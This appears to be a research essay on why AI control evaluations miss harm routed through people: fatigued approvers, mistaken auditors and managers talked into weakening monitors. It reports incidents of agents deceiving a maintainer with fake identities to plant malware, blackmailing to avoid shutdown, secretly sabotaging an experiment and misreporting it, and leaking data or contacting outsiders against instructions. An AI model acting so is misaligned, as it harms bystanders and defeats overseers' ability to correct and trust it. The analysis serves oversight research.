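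A reviewer may approve the same dangerous code whether an agent hid a missing test or never knew it was missing. Existing benchmarks would often miss both cases. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all tested for fabrication, but only 18% for omission. Three touched on pragmatic distortion, but none made it the main subject.

The clearest example of deference is the tired approver, who stops paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to run commands or take similar steps. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the approval rate alone proves little, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude put to them.

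Anthropic then hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, changed the text of one approval request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers knew the environment was artificial and that a mistake would not harm them, so people protecting their own files might do better. Even so, the testers were far from the perfect approvers that a test might assume. Anthropic has since made an automated check the default on most of its plans, so software now usually does the approving there.

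No one deceived or persuaded these testers into treating the requests as routine. If an agent deliberately exploited an approver's fatigue, El-Sayed and colleagues could call it manipulation, but the approver's click would look the same in the log in either case.

If someone hides instructions in the documentation of the compression library, and the manager's AI assistant reads and obeys them, that is prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes it as a type of social engineering aimed at conversational AI. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) proposes the term "synthetic social engineering" for deliberately misleading an AI through social cues, such as a claim to authority. The definition excludes ordinary errors, honest disagreement and persuasion within an authorised task. The two terms overlap because hidden text can contain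 both an instruction and a false claim that the user has approved it.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) defines persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents without assuming that the agents have human feelings. For example, one agent could coerce another by threatening its ability to finish a task or use a tool.

The comparison with people is useful for defence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) likens an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, and limits how much the worker can give away. But the target is software, which matters for a control evaluation because testers can include the assistant, plant the text and reset everything afterwards without human participants. A person is involved only if the assistant passes on something misleading or asks for an approval.

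Finally, suppose the first developer is about to leave the company and asks the agent to copy customers' bank details to a private drive, and the agent does so. The agent has supplied the means for a harm the developer wanted. If the developer had asked for a fraudulent email to a colleague, the colleague would be the target, but Shkolnikov would still attribute the deceptive aim to the developer unless the model itself chose to mislead for the sake of the effect. Anthropic generally holds Claude to a higher standard for harm that nobody requested. By its analogy, a financial adviser who makes bad investments unprompted is more culpable than one who makes them on the client's instructions, although both may have acted wrongly.

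A control evaluation covers harm that the AI attempts on its own initiative, so the company needs separate tests for misuse. A harmful request counts as misuse only if the idea came from the user. If the agent had spent weeks encouraging the developer's grievance against the company, the log might still show nothing worse than a user's instruction on the final day. A tester would have to read the earlier conversations and judge whether the developer would have made the request without them.

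### Effect first, then cause

If a control evaluation includes a person as a safeguard, it has to measure what that person decides. A tired approver or a reviewer with an incomplete summary can let harm through without any intent on the AI's part, so a test that counted only proven deception would miss these failures.

Counting suspicious messages would not be enough to measure harm. Akbulut and colleagues separate process harm, which comes from subverting someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on what the person then believes or does. In their nine studies, with 10,101 participants, how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

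Testers need a baseline to measure an effect. Carroll and colleagues warn against using a person's original state, since people change their minds without being manipulated and often benefit from doing so. For the code reviewer, a better baseline is the decision they would have made with all the material facts and time to consider them. This baseline isn't enough for the manager, who might grant the wider permissions even when fully informed. So the test also has to record what the agent could do afterwards and whether the safeguards still stopped its attacks.

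The kind of influence also matters when the company decides what to change and whom to hold responsible. Shi and colleagues argue that better training signals can reduce misleading habits, whereas strategic deception calls for constraints on the model's objectives and ways to detect when its goals diverge from the intended ones. Neither remedy would help an approver who has stopped reading requests. That person needs fewer of them or an automated check. The manager who heard an honest argument doesn't need better information, but the company could require a second person who hasn't been talking to the agent to approve any change in its permissions.

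## Why a good safety score does not cover harm done through people

Suppose a control evaluation finds that the safeguards around the payroll company's coding agent stop 99% of attacks. The company might conclude that even a hostile agent would have only a 1% chance of doing serious harm. This does not follow if the agent had nobody to influence during the test. The argument has four premises:

1. The score limits the risk only from actions that the test allows.
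2. The test leaves people out or fixes how they behave.
3. In deployment, people have authority that the AI lacks.
4. The AI can influence those people.

If all four are true, the score does not put an upper limit on the risk in deployment. This does not mean that the deployment is dangerous. The risk of harm done through people could be tiny, but the evaluation provides no evidence about it either way.

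### The four premises

Premise 1 follows from how evaluators calculate measured safety. If A is the set of attacks that the test allows, and s(a) is the share of attempts with attack a that the safeguards stop, then a perfect red team would find

measured safety = the lowest s(a) for any attack a in A.

Now suppose the deployment allows one more attack, b. True safety is then the lower of measured safety and s(b), so it can be far below the score but never above it. A better red team will find stronger attacks in A but learn nothing about b.

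In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) put 75 harmful requests from a standard benchmark to a small open model, first in English and then in five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave 35 to the 375 translated requests. Testing only in English would therefore have produced a perfect score. The exact rate in the other languages is uncertain, because the requests were machine-translated and another model judged the answers. Gaikwad argues that automated attacks cannot fix this problem, because searching a fixed list of harms more thoroughly cannot show that the list is incomplete.

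His main precedent is *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993), a study of cash machine fraud that Anderson carried out while advising customers who were suing their banks. The machines' security designers had worried most about skilled attackers breaking the encryption. Anderson interviewed former bank employees and criminals, and found that most frauds came from implementation errors and poor management. Anderson's examples included thefts by the banks' own staff. Customers could therefore lose money even if the encryption was as strong as its designers believed.

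Premise 2 describes the usual test set-up. An unmodelled target is a person the AI can influence in deployment but not in the test. The person may be absent from the test, like a colleague who never appears, or present but impossible to influence, like an auditor who always judges correctly.

A published safety case shows how this omission can affect a company's conclusions. In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming because it was not good enough at acting covertly or understanding its own situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument that took about four person-months. The reviewers divided the deployed system into eleven components, two of which were human roles, and found that the evaluations had tested only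 the language model. The argument also relied on people to oversee the model, but the reviewers wrote that this oversight was "assumed, not evidenced."

Google DeepMind's tests measured the model's abilities, so they were not control evaluations, but they have the same gap. The reviewers had little contact with the company and could not tell whether it had used the safety case to make a deployment decision. They thought the gaps were typical of the field.

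As for premise 3, an engineer at the payroll company can issue a credential and a manager can remove an approval step, while the agent can do neither. One such decision can be very costly. Barrett and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that deployed faulty code in 2012. The code sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. A bad change reached a system with a lot of power and the ordinary controls failed, without any involvement from an AI or any unusual skill at hiding.

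Premise 4 requires only that the chance of influence is large enough to matter. AI systems have changed people's minds in experiments, and agents have pressured real people, as in the incident AISI reported in August 2026. The payroll company cannot tell from either fact how likely its own employees are to take a harmful step.

### An upper limit with two parts

A human-mediated path is a route to harm in which a person, moved by the AI, takes or permits the decisive step. The AI need not have meant to influence that person. If we call the chance of harm along such a path the probability of harm through people, then

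deployed risk ≤ (1 − measured safety) + probability of harm through people.

Deployed risk here is the chance of harm over the whole deployment, given that the AI is trying to cause it. The inequality holds because the chance that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, even if the two routes are not independent.

The term 1 − measured safety is a fair limit on the risk through tools only if the red team is at least as good at attacking as the AI, the test resembles the deployment, and the company withdraws the model the first time it catches an attack. The inequality also assumes that tools and people are the only routes to harm. Any other route that the test left out would need its own term.

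A typical control evaluation estimates only the risk of harm through the agent's tools. If that risk is 1% and the risk of harm through people is 18%, the total is 19%. Better monitoring of the agent's code might cut the 1% to 0.1%. A team that looked only at its score would then think it had made the deployment ten times safer, but the total risk would have fallen only to 18.1%.

Dassanayake and colleagues propose a safety case that assesses cyber attacks and manipulation of employees separately. Their example starts with the claim that the chance of a model copying its own weights out of the company is below a limit, such as one in a million per year. The claim has a branch for each risk, and the company needs evidence for both, because even a perfect result on cyber attacks would not show that the total risk is below the limit.

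### Three ways for harm to get past the test

The table gives an example of each way. All the figures are illustrative and do not come from any real system.

| What goes wrong | Risk according to the test | Added risk through people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted act: a person does something harmful that the test could not include | 1% | 18% | 19% |
| Wrong verdict: an auditor clears a harmful action | 10% | 27% | 37% |
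| Changed settings: a manager weakens the safeguards after the test | 10% | 20% | 30% |

**An omitted act.** Suppose measured safety is 0.99 and employees have 2,000 conversations with the agent, which is fewer than seven each in a company of 300. Each conversation carries a 1-in-10,000 chance that someone takes a harmful step, such as giving the agent a permanent administrator credential. If the conversations are independent, the chance that this happens at least once is

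1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

The overall chance depends on the assumption that the conversations are independent. If an agent's request would work on everyone or on no one, the overall chance could be as low as 1 in 10,000. However the conversations are related, it cannot exceed 20%, the sum of the 2,000 separate chances. The 1-in-10,000 rate itself is more uncertain, because a hostile agent could choose whom to approach and when.

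Anderson did a similar calculation for cash machines. He guessed that about 1 in 10,000 transactions went wrong, which meant that roughly one in four customers who used a machine every week for 50 years would have a problem. Banks could therefore find errors in almost none of a day's transactions, even though a large share of their customers would eventually be affected.

Rates this low are difficult to measure. If the company ran a trial of 2,000 conversations before the deployment, it would have an 82% chance of seeing no harmful step. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 conversations without a harmful step. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight sets of AI safety tests and found that they were adequate for frequent kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

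A limit that sounds strict for one attempt can also be too loose for a whole deployment. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, for example, that a company could call a model incapable of manipulation if it were 99% confident that the model succeeds in less than 0.1% of attempts on each test task. A model with a 0.1% success rate would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 2,000 independent attempts.

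Suppose the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions. The test assumes that the auditor recognises all of these as harmful, so measured safety is 90%. In deployment, the auditor wrongly clears 30% of the flagged harmful actions. The safeguards then stop 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of harmful actions, assuming the auditor is equally likely to misjudge any of the flagged ones.

A better monitor can raise safety only a little. Even if it flagged every harmful action, the auditor would still clear 30% of them, so safety would be 70%.

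The test may also have led the red team to choose the wrong attack. Suppose the monitor flags one attack 90% of the time and another 99% of the time. With a perfect auditor, as in the test, the first attack is stronger because it is flagged less often. But suppose a real auditor clears the first attack 30% of the time after it is flagged, and clears the second 60% of the time because it looks innocent to a person. The safeguards then stop 63% of attempts with the first attack, but only about 40% with the second. The red team had no reason to look for actions that seem innocent to people, because seeming innocent did not help an attack get past the perfect auditor.

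Auditors in the study by Shenoy and colleagues were often wrong. Barrett and colleagues mention several reasons auditors can make mistakes, including fatigue, time pressure, too much trust in automated systems, and manipulation by the model's outputs. They add that a reviewer may lack the context to tell scheming from normal behaviour.

A correct verdict may not stop an attack. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which draws lessons from security incidents at AI companies, adds that a reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome as well as enough time and information. Anderson found a technical version of this failure at banks. Their security devices could warn that someone was experimenting with the system, but the banks usually had no software to pass the warning to anyone who could act on it.

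**Changed settings.** Suppose again that the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions, and this time the auditor makes no mistakes. After some months, the agent convinces the engineering manager that the security team spends too much time on false alarms. The manager cuts the review budget, so the team raises the monitor's alarm threshold, and the monitor now flags only 70% of harmful actions. The risk from an attack has tripled from 10% to 30%, although the monitor and the auditor are as good as before.

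These figures apply once the manager has agreed. If there were only a one-in-four chance of that, the expected increase would be 5 percentage points, for a total risk of 15%. On the other hand, the problems can combine. If the flag rate is 70% and the auditor also clears 30% of flagged attacks, the safeguards stop 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. (With fewer cases to review, the auditor might make fewer mistakes, so this could be too pessimistic.)

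A change in settings can do more damage than one mistaken approval because it affects every later attack. It may also outlast the model that caused it. Barrett and colleagues describe how one model could weaken a company's defences and a more capable successor could exploit this. They also think safeguards could erode without any hostile intent. For example, a team starts by giving an agent small jobs and checking everything. The agent does well, so the team gives it more freedom and checks less, until nobody understands the work well enough to notice a problem. Each step may seem reasonable, but the old safety score no longer applies to the system the team is using.

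### Worst-case assumptions about the model only

Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* lists assumptions that make control evaluations demanding, including that the AI is always trying to get past the safeguards and knows exactly what they are. A reader could reasonably expect a good score under these assumptions to be a cautious estimate of safety.

The typical control evaluation assumes the worst about the AI model but assumes that the people around it behave perfectly. The auditor never errs, the manager never changes the settings, and no colleague ever hands over a password. The red team may be much better at attacking than the real model, which would make the safety score too low, while assuming perfect staff makes it too high. Nobody can tell from the score which error is larger.

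In nuclear security, the worst case that a plant must plan for includes insiders. US regulations require nuclear plants to design their protection around a "design basis threat", which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains as a general description of the attackers that a site must be able to defend against with high assurance. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes these attackers as armed, trained and helped by someone inside, either actively, such as by disabling alarms, or passively, such as by providing information. The rule also lists an internal threat separately, so a plant could not meet it by showing only that it can stop outsiders.

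The comparison is imperfect because an employee may help an AI without knowing it. This strengthens the case for including employees in control evaluations, since background checks and loyalty would not prevent unwitting help.

### Four objections

Evaluators could reply that their score applies only within the test's stated scope, and that nobody should fault the test for what lies outside it. Ordinary penetration tests, in which security experts try to break into a system, are conditional in the same way. According to *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026), their findings hold within the boundaries and assumptions that the experts set beforehand. Safety cases can be conditional too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that is safe when it handles only text from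 internal sources and only authorised employees use it.

A control evaluation without people can be a good test, but it is a mistake to ignore the test's conditions when using its score. A company deciding whether to deploy an agent needs to know the risk with its actual staff. It can enforce some conditions, for instance by blocking every input except text, but it can't ensure that no employee will ever be misled. Restricting access to authorised employees, for example, limits who may use the system but not what the system might get them to do.

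People also tend to drop conditions when they summarise an argument. Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case, which mainly claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The evidence concerned only harm through scheming, in one loosely defined setting. The reviewers recommended either narrowing the claim or adding arguments about other routes to harm, such as a model getting employees to reduce oversight.

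A more practical objection is that a monitor can read the agent's messages as well as its code. The company already has the messages, and Dassanayake and colleagues recommend monitoring them. They also suggest having a second AI question the agent about its claims, and removing personal details about employees from the agent's memory so it cannot build profiles of them.

In the example with 2,000 conversations, a monitor that caught 80% of the dangerous ones before anyone acted on them would cut the risk from 18% to about 4%. That is still four times the 1% risk through tools, and the company would have to find out whether 80% was realistic, which it could not learn from a test on code. Persuasion is hard to tell from ordinary help, and Dassanayake and colleagues warn that manipulation can also build up over many conversations that each seem harmless.

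Some of the influence may also happen outside what a monitor can check. When the developer at the payroll company tells the infrastructure engineer that the agent needs live data, the developer is passing on the agent's argument in a conversation between two people. If the monitor flags a message, an auditor still has to judge it and may reach the wrong verdict.

The third objection is that people are a defence as well as a weakness. An employee might refuse a strange request, notice that a file has changed or report an agent that keeps asking for access. A test without people leaves out this help, so the true risk could be lower than the measured risk. Suppose 10% of attacks get past the safeguards in the test, but alert employees would catch half of those in deployment. If employees caused no new problems, 5% of attacks would succeed in deployment.

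The inequality gives only an upper limit, so the benefits and dangers of having people around could still cancel out. However, the usual test already includes the benefit of one human defence, the auditor, and assumes that it works perfectly. It includes none of the ways that the auditor or anyone else could fail. A company would have to measure both the benefits and the dangers before claiming that they cancel out.

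Adding more people helps only if they make up their own minds. If two approvers each have a 1-in-100 chance of accepting a harmful request, and they decide independently, the chance that both accept it is 1 in 10,000. If the second simply trusts the first, the chance that both accept is still 1 in 100. The banks that Anderson studied had tried to use this kind of protection, with security that was supposed to make systematic fraud impossible unless at least two employees worked together. Most seem to have failed, usually because of bad implementation or disorderly administration.

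Finally, current models may not be inclined to harm anyone. *The changing north star of AI control*, a post by researchers in the field, says that current models are probably not scheming and that control is likely to be useful mainly for future ones. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

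If that is correct, the overall risk from deliberate attacks is far lower than the figures above, which all assume a hostile AI. With a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model is hostile, a 19% risk of harm from a hostile model adds about 0.02 percentage points to the overall risk. But the same reasoning applies to sabotage through code. A company that runs control evaluations has decided not to rely on its model's good intentions, so it would be inconsistent to rely on them only for harm done through people.

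The evidence about intentions is also limited. Bowman and colleagues assessed models from the summer of 2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones. According to *Extending control evaluations to non scheming threats*, a model that behaved well in every test could still be more dangerous in deployment, because it meets unfamiliar situations and has many more opportunities to do harm. Dassanayake and colleagues think current methods are not enough to show that a highly capable model can be trusted not to manipulate people.

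An agent with good intentions could still cause harm through people. Suppose that half of the 1-in-10,000 chance of a harmful step in each conversation came from employees accepting, out of ordinary deference, bad suggestions that the agent made in good faith. Over 2,000 independent conversations, that alone would give about a 10% chance of at least one harmful step.

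## Whether AI agents turn to people to reach a goal

In 2025 and 2026, several AI agents approached people nobody had expected them to approach and deceived some of them, usually while working on a task that someone had given them. These cases matter because an agent that can influence people might never try to. If agents had used only their software tools, even when a person stood between them and a goal, harm done through people would be mostly a theoretical worry.

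### The attack on an open-source project

UK AISI reported the best-documented case in August 2026. It was comparing two versions of a cyber range, a simulated network that agents try to break into. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts, including 43 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

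Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, or about one in five. But most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and some did not involve deceiving anyone. According to Country News, OpenAI said its agent's two actions were uses of the internet that the prompt had forbidden.

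The agent behind the sustained effort searched GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, for words connected with the exercise. It found a public project that had nothing to do with AISI and treated it as a way into the simulated network. It proposed a code change containing malware. The change could take effect only if a maintainer accepted it, so the agent researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press for approval.

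A bystander noticed the malware and warned the maintainer. SC Media, citing Reuters, identified the bystander as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. The agent used a second account to try to discredit Demir, edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

AISI learned of this on the morning of 28 July, when its security team received an alert about data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff looked into the run, found the malicious change and shut down every run within an hour. By then the agent had been writing to people under false names, but this had not triggered an alert.

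AISI found no resulting real-world harm. However, a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment made for suspicious software, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. This detail comes from a timeline in AISI's technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. AISI concluded that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

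This was AISI's first case of such severe deception "targeted at a real person, unprompted, in the real world", according to the technical report quoted in *UK Cyber Test*, an article by the software security company Socket. Other agents had recently broken into real computer systems during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI regarded the deception of people as the biggest difference between those incidents and its own.

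### What AISI thinks went wrong

AISI's main explanation is persistence. The agent kept looking for ways to complete a hard task, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people, though nobody had told it to.

Mistakes in the set-up made the task harder. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the exercise. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. This cannot fully explain the misbehaviour, which also occurred in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to succeed as intended.

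The prompt also included no instructions to stay off the open internet or avoid social engineering. It had not been clear to AISI that a model with alignment training would need such instructions.

AISI admitted that it "did not anticipate" agents using their internet access to direct action at real people. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The exercise measured hacking skill and was not a control evaluation, but it also left out people as targets. Its designers built a network for the agent to attack and did not model the maintainer, a stranger from whom the agent sought help.

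AISI observed a small number of events under very specific conditions, with the internet open and the filters off, and could not say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. It saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. To check whether it had missed earlier cases, it began searching its archive and had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI was also unsure whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

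### Whether the agent took the maintainer for a real person

In its written reasoning, the agent called the people it was deceiving "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If the agent believed they were invented, the incident is weaker evidence about how it would treat people it knew to be real.

AISI's own researchers tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) by returning to the point just before the agent proposed the malicious change. An agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from there. The researchers edited this summary, first removing wording that described real people as simulated, then adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In some runs they let the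 model continue its task, with another AI inventing the internet's responses so that nobody could be harmed. In others they asked the model directly about the maintainer.

When they asked, the extra information made a difference. After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. When they let it work, the information made no difference. Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or continued preparing it, in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still did so in 3 runs out of 25. (People usually put such a ban in the original instructions, where a model might give it more weight than in a summary.)

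The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were also poor. In about 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% of answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its environment was artificial, although Mythos 5 itself came into use in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of invalid argument across the models they tested, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was not real.

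The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" because the errors all favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on, whereas random mistakes would have gone both ways. Lack of ability doesn't explain the errors either, since less capable Anthropic models made fewer. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, regardless of what they had to conclude to do so. They describe their evidence for this as fairly indirect. It depends heavily on what the model wrote about itself, which may not reflect what drove its behaviour.

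Anthropic reached a similar view of four other incidents, in which Claude models gained access to outside computer systems during hacking exercises that were connected to the internet by mistake. It found biased reasoning and recklessness, but no goals beyond the assigned task. Claude did not try to conceal evidence of its actions in those cases. In AISI's case the agent did hide things, though from the maintainer and the student.

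AISI ran the exercise and Anthropic built the model, so each has a stake in the results. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent review. METR is also investigating Anthropic's four incidents.

### Whether other models do the same

Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the incident was a fluke. Each exercise gave the model a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason when it didn't.

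| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not permitted |
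| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A model could deliver the code without persuading anyone, so these rates don't measure how often models deceive people. Opus 4.8, for example, tried to influence a human reviewer in 11 of its 200 runs.

The last column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but its reasoning suggests that this was mostly because it lacked the opportunity. A model held back by obstacles may behave differently once someone removes them, for instance by giving it a working email account. Likewise, when an agent contacts nobody in a test that includes no people, that is not evidence of restraint.

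Anthropic's more recent models did much better than Mythos 5, which may mean that the company has improved their training. But they also recognised far more often that they were in a test of alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real. The test may instead have made GPT-6 Astra look worse. In 89% of runs it stated that its tools were returning invented results, and it might be more careful if it thought the results were genuine.

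The rates also depend on the scenario. In Anthropic's own version of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The two newer models had each attempted a delivery in at most 1% of AISI's runs.

In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 attempted a delivery more than seven times as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ordinary testing before release had not revealed this difference, and Anthropic had rated the two models' behaviour as roughly comparable. Some of the gap may be an artefact, because Opus 4.8 ran out of memory before the end of most of its runs.

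### Four other cases

The table compares four more cases in which an agent turned to people. Only the first was a simulation.

| Case | Who the agent targeted | Had the designers planned for that person? | What limited the harm | What the agent was after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail tests, 2025 | A fictional user | Yes, they wrote the person into the story | Nobody was real | Avoiding shutdown |
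| Matplotlib, February 2026 | A volunteer maintainer | Nothing suggests it | Nothing prevented the attack on him | Getting its code accepted |
| Police tip, July 2026 | Philadelphia police | No, Anthropic called the action unintended | The tip ended up marked as spam | Unclear |
| Cass, reported November 2026 | A newspaper editor, a museum and an MP | Only in general, since they gave it real accounts | Nobody bought anything | Making a sale before a deadline |

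**Blackmail.** In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere placed models from several companies in fictional workplaces. Some of the models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. This is the closest of the four cases to a hostile goal, but the experimenters had designed the dilemma to test whether a model would resort to blackmail. The models are also old, and Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

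Lynch and colleagues looked for newer failures and found some that involved people. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a fictional research project and objected to an experiment. The project lead overruled it and restricted where it could post. Gemini then secretly disabled the experiment and reported that it had completed successfully. It disclosed this only when the lead asked directly what had run. Gemini interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs of the simulation and concealed this in 11 of them. Only one of eleven other models hid an intervention, and it did so once.

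In another simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was misleading investors. In some runs it helped him. In one run it sent facts from his files to the lawyer handling the company's closure and later warned the investors, although he had told it to stop. The warning was honest and the motive looks decent, but the agent turned to outsiders for a purpose nobody had given it. An agent that was wrong about the fraud could have seriously harmed the founder by doing the same thing.

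These simulations are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and adjusted the scenarios until they found them. Gemini's output in 12 of its 20 runs also included a statement that it might be in a test.

Matplotlib is a widely used library for drawing charts. In February 2026, one of its maintainers rejected a code change from an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source system that gives an AI broad access to its owner's tools. According to Lynch and colleagues, the agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to coerce him into reversing the decision. As in AISI's incident, the agent wanted a stranger to accept its code and pressured him when he was in the way. Refusing prevented the harm in AISI's incident but provoked it here. It is unclear from the attack alone how much of the hostility came from instructions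 the agent's owner had written.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In one of them, Fortune reported, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. This is weak evidence that agents use people as a means to a goal. Anthropic found that in most of the disclosed cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped, which suggests persistence or carelessness more than a wish to mislead detectives. But a false tip can waste an investigator's time whatever the reason for it. Detecting and reporting this one took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

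Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes Cass, an OpenClaw agent built by the mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis. They gave it email, social media accounts and a payment card for about two weeks. When asked to report a pothole, Cass filed a complaint and also wrote to Fry's member of Parliament, signing the letter with Fry's name. Later, when Cass was running an online mug shop, the team told it they would switch it off and erase its memory if it had not made a sale by 9 a.m. Cass wrote to a newspaper's technology editor, approached the Science Museum in London and sent many messages and posts.

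Cass truthfully told the editor about its deadline and what would happen if it failed. This was not deception, but it was an emotional appeal to someone with no connection to the experiment. The Parliament letter is arguably more worrying for an employer, because no one had threatened Cass when it used another person's name. It did so only to be thorough in dealing with a pothole.

Fry's team also showed how easily a person can influence an agent. The team had told Cass not to share anything sensitive with a particular engineer. Fry then contacted Cass from another phone number, posing as that engineer, and Cass handed over its passwords and then posted them on a public website.

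### The case against reading much into this

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind these incidents. Machine-learning systems have long technically achieved goals through shortcuts their designers never intended. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Willison found the AISI incident "entirely unsurprising" because the agents had open internet access and no filters. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed a lack of monitoring for this and several similar incidents.

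AISI has acknowledged that its choices made the incident possible. Better monitoring would probably have ended it sooner. None of the real cases shows an agent with a settled wish to hurt anyone.

Serious incidents also seem to be rare. After its agents attacked outside systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity. The search covered only Anthropic's testing and training, so it would not have found AISI's incident or anything that happened on a customer's computers.

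Mitchell's explanation is less convincing on the choice of target. AISI had asked its agents to hack a simulated network, not to deceive a volunteer programmer. Models also differed widely on the same exercises, with attempted deliveries ranging from none to 60%. If being asked to hack were enough to explain the behaviour, the models should have acted more alike. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the research organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that companies "still can't" prevent this behaviour, despite having enormous financial reasons to do so. He bases this conclusion on such incidents at several developers.

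The sceptical reading is also less reassuring for control evaluations than it might seem, because these tests assume a hostile AI anyway and their designers need to know which routes it would find. If an agent that is only trying to finish a hacking exercise will invent false identities to get past a maintainer, testers have little reason to assume that a hostile agent would overlook the infrastructure engineer at the payroll company.

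The incidents are poor evidence of how well such an attempt would work. The AISI agent argued in public with someone who had spotted its malware, and Cass didn't sell any mugs. But most of the people these agents approached were strangers with no reason to trust them, and open-source maintainers are used to rejecting code from people they don't know. The payroll company's engineer, by contrast, would be hearing about a real project from an agent that colleagues use every day.

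## How far AI systems can move people

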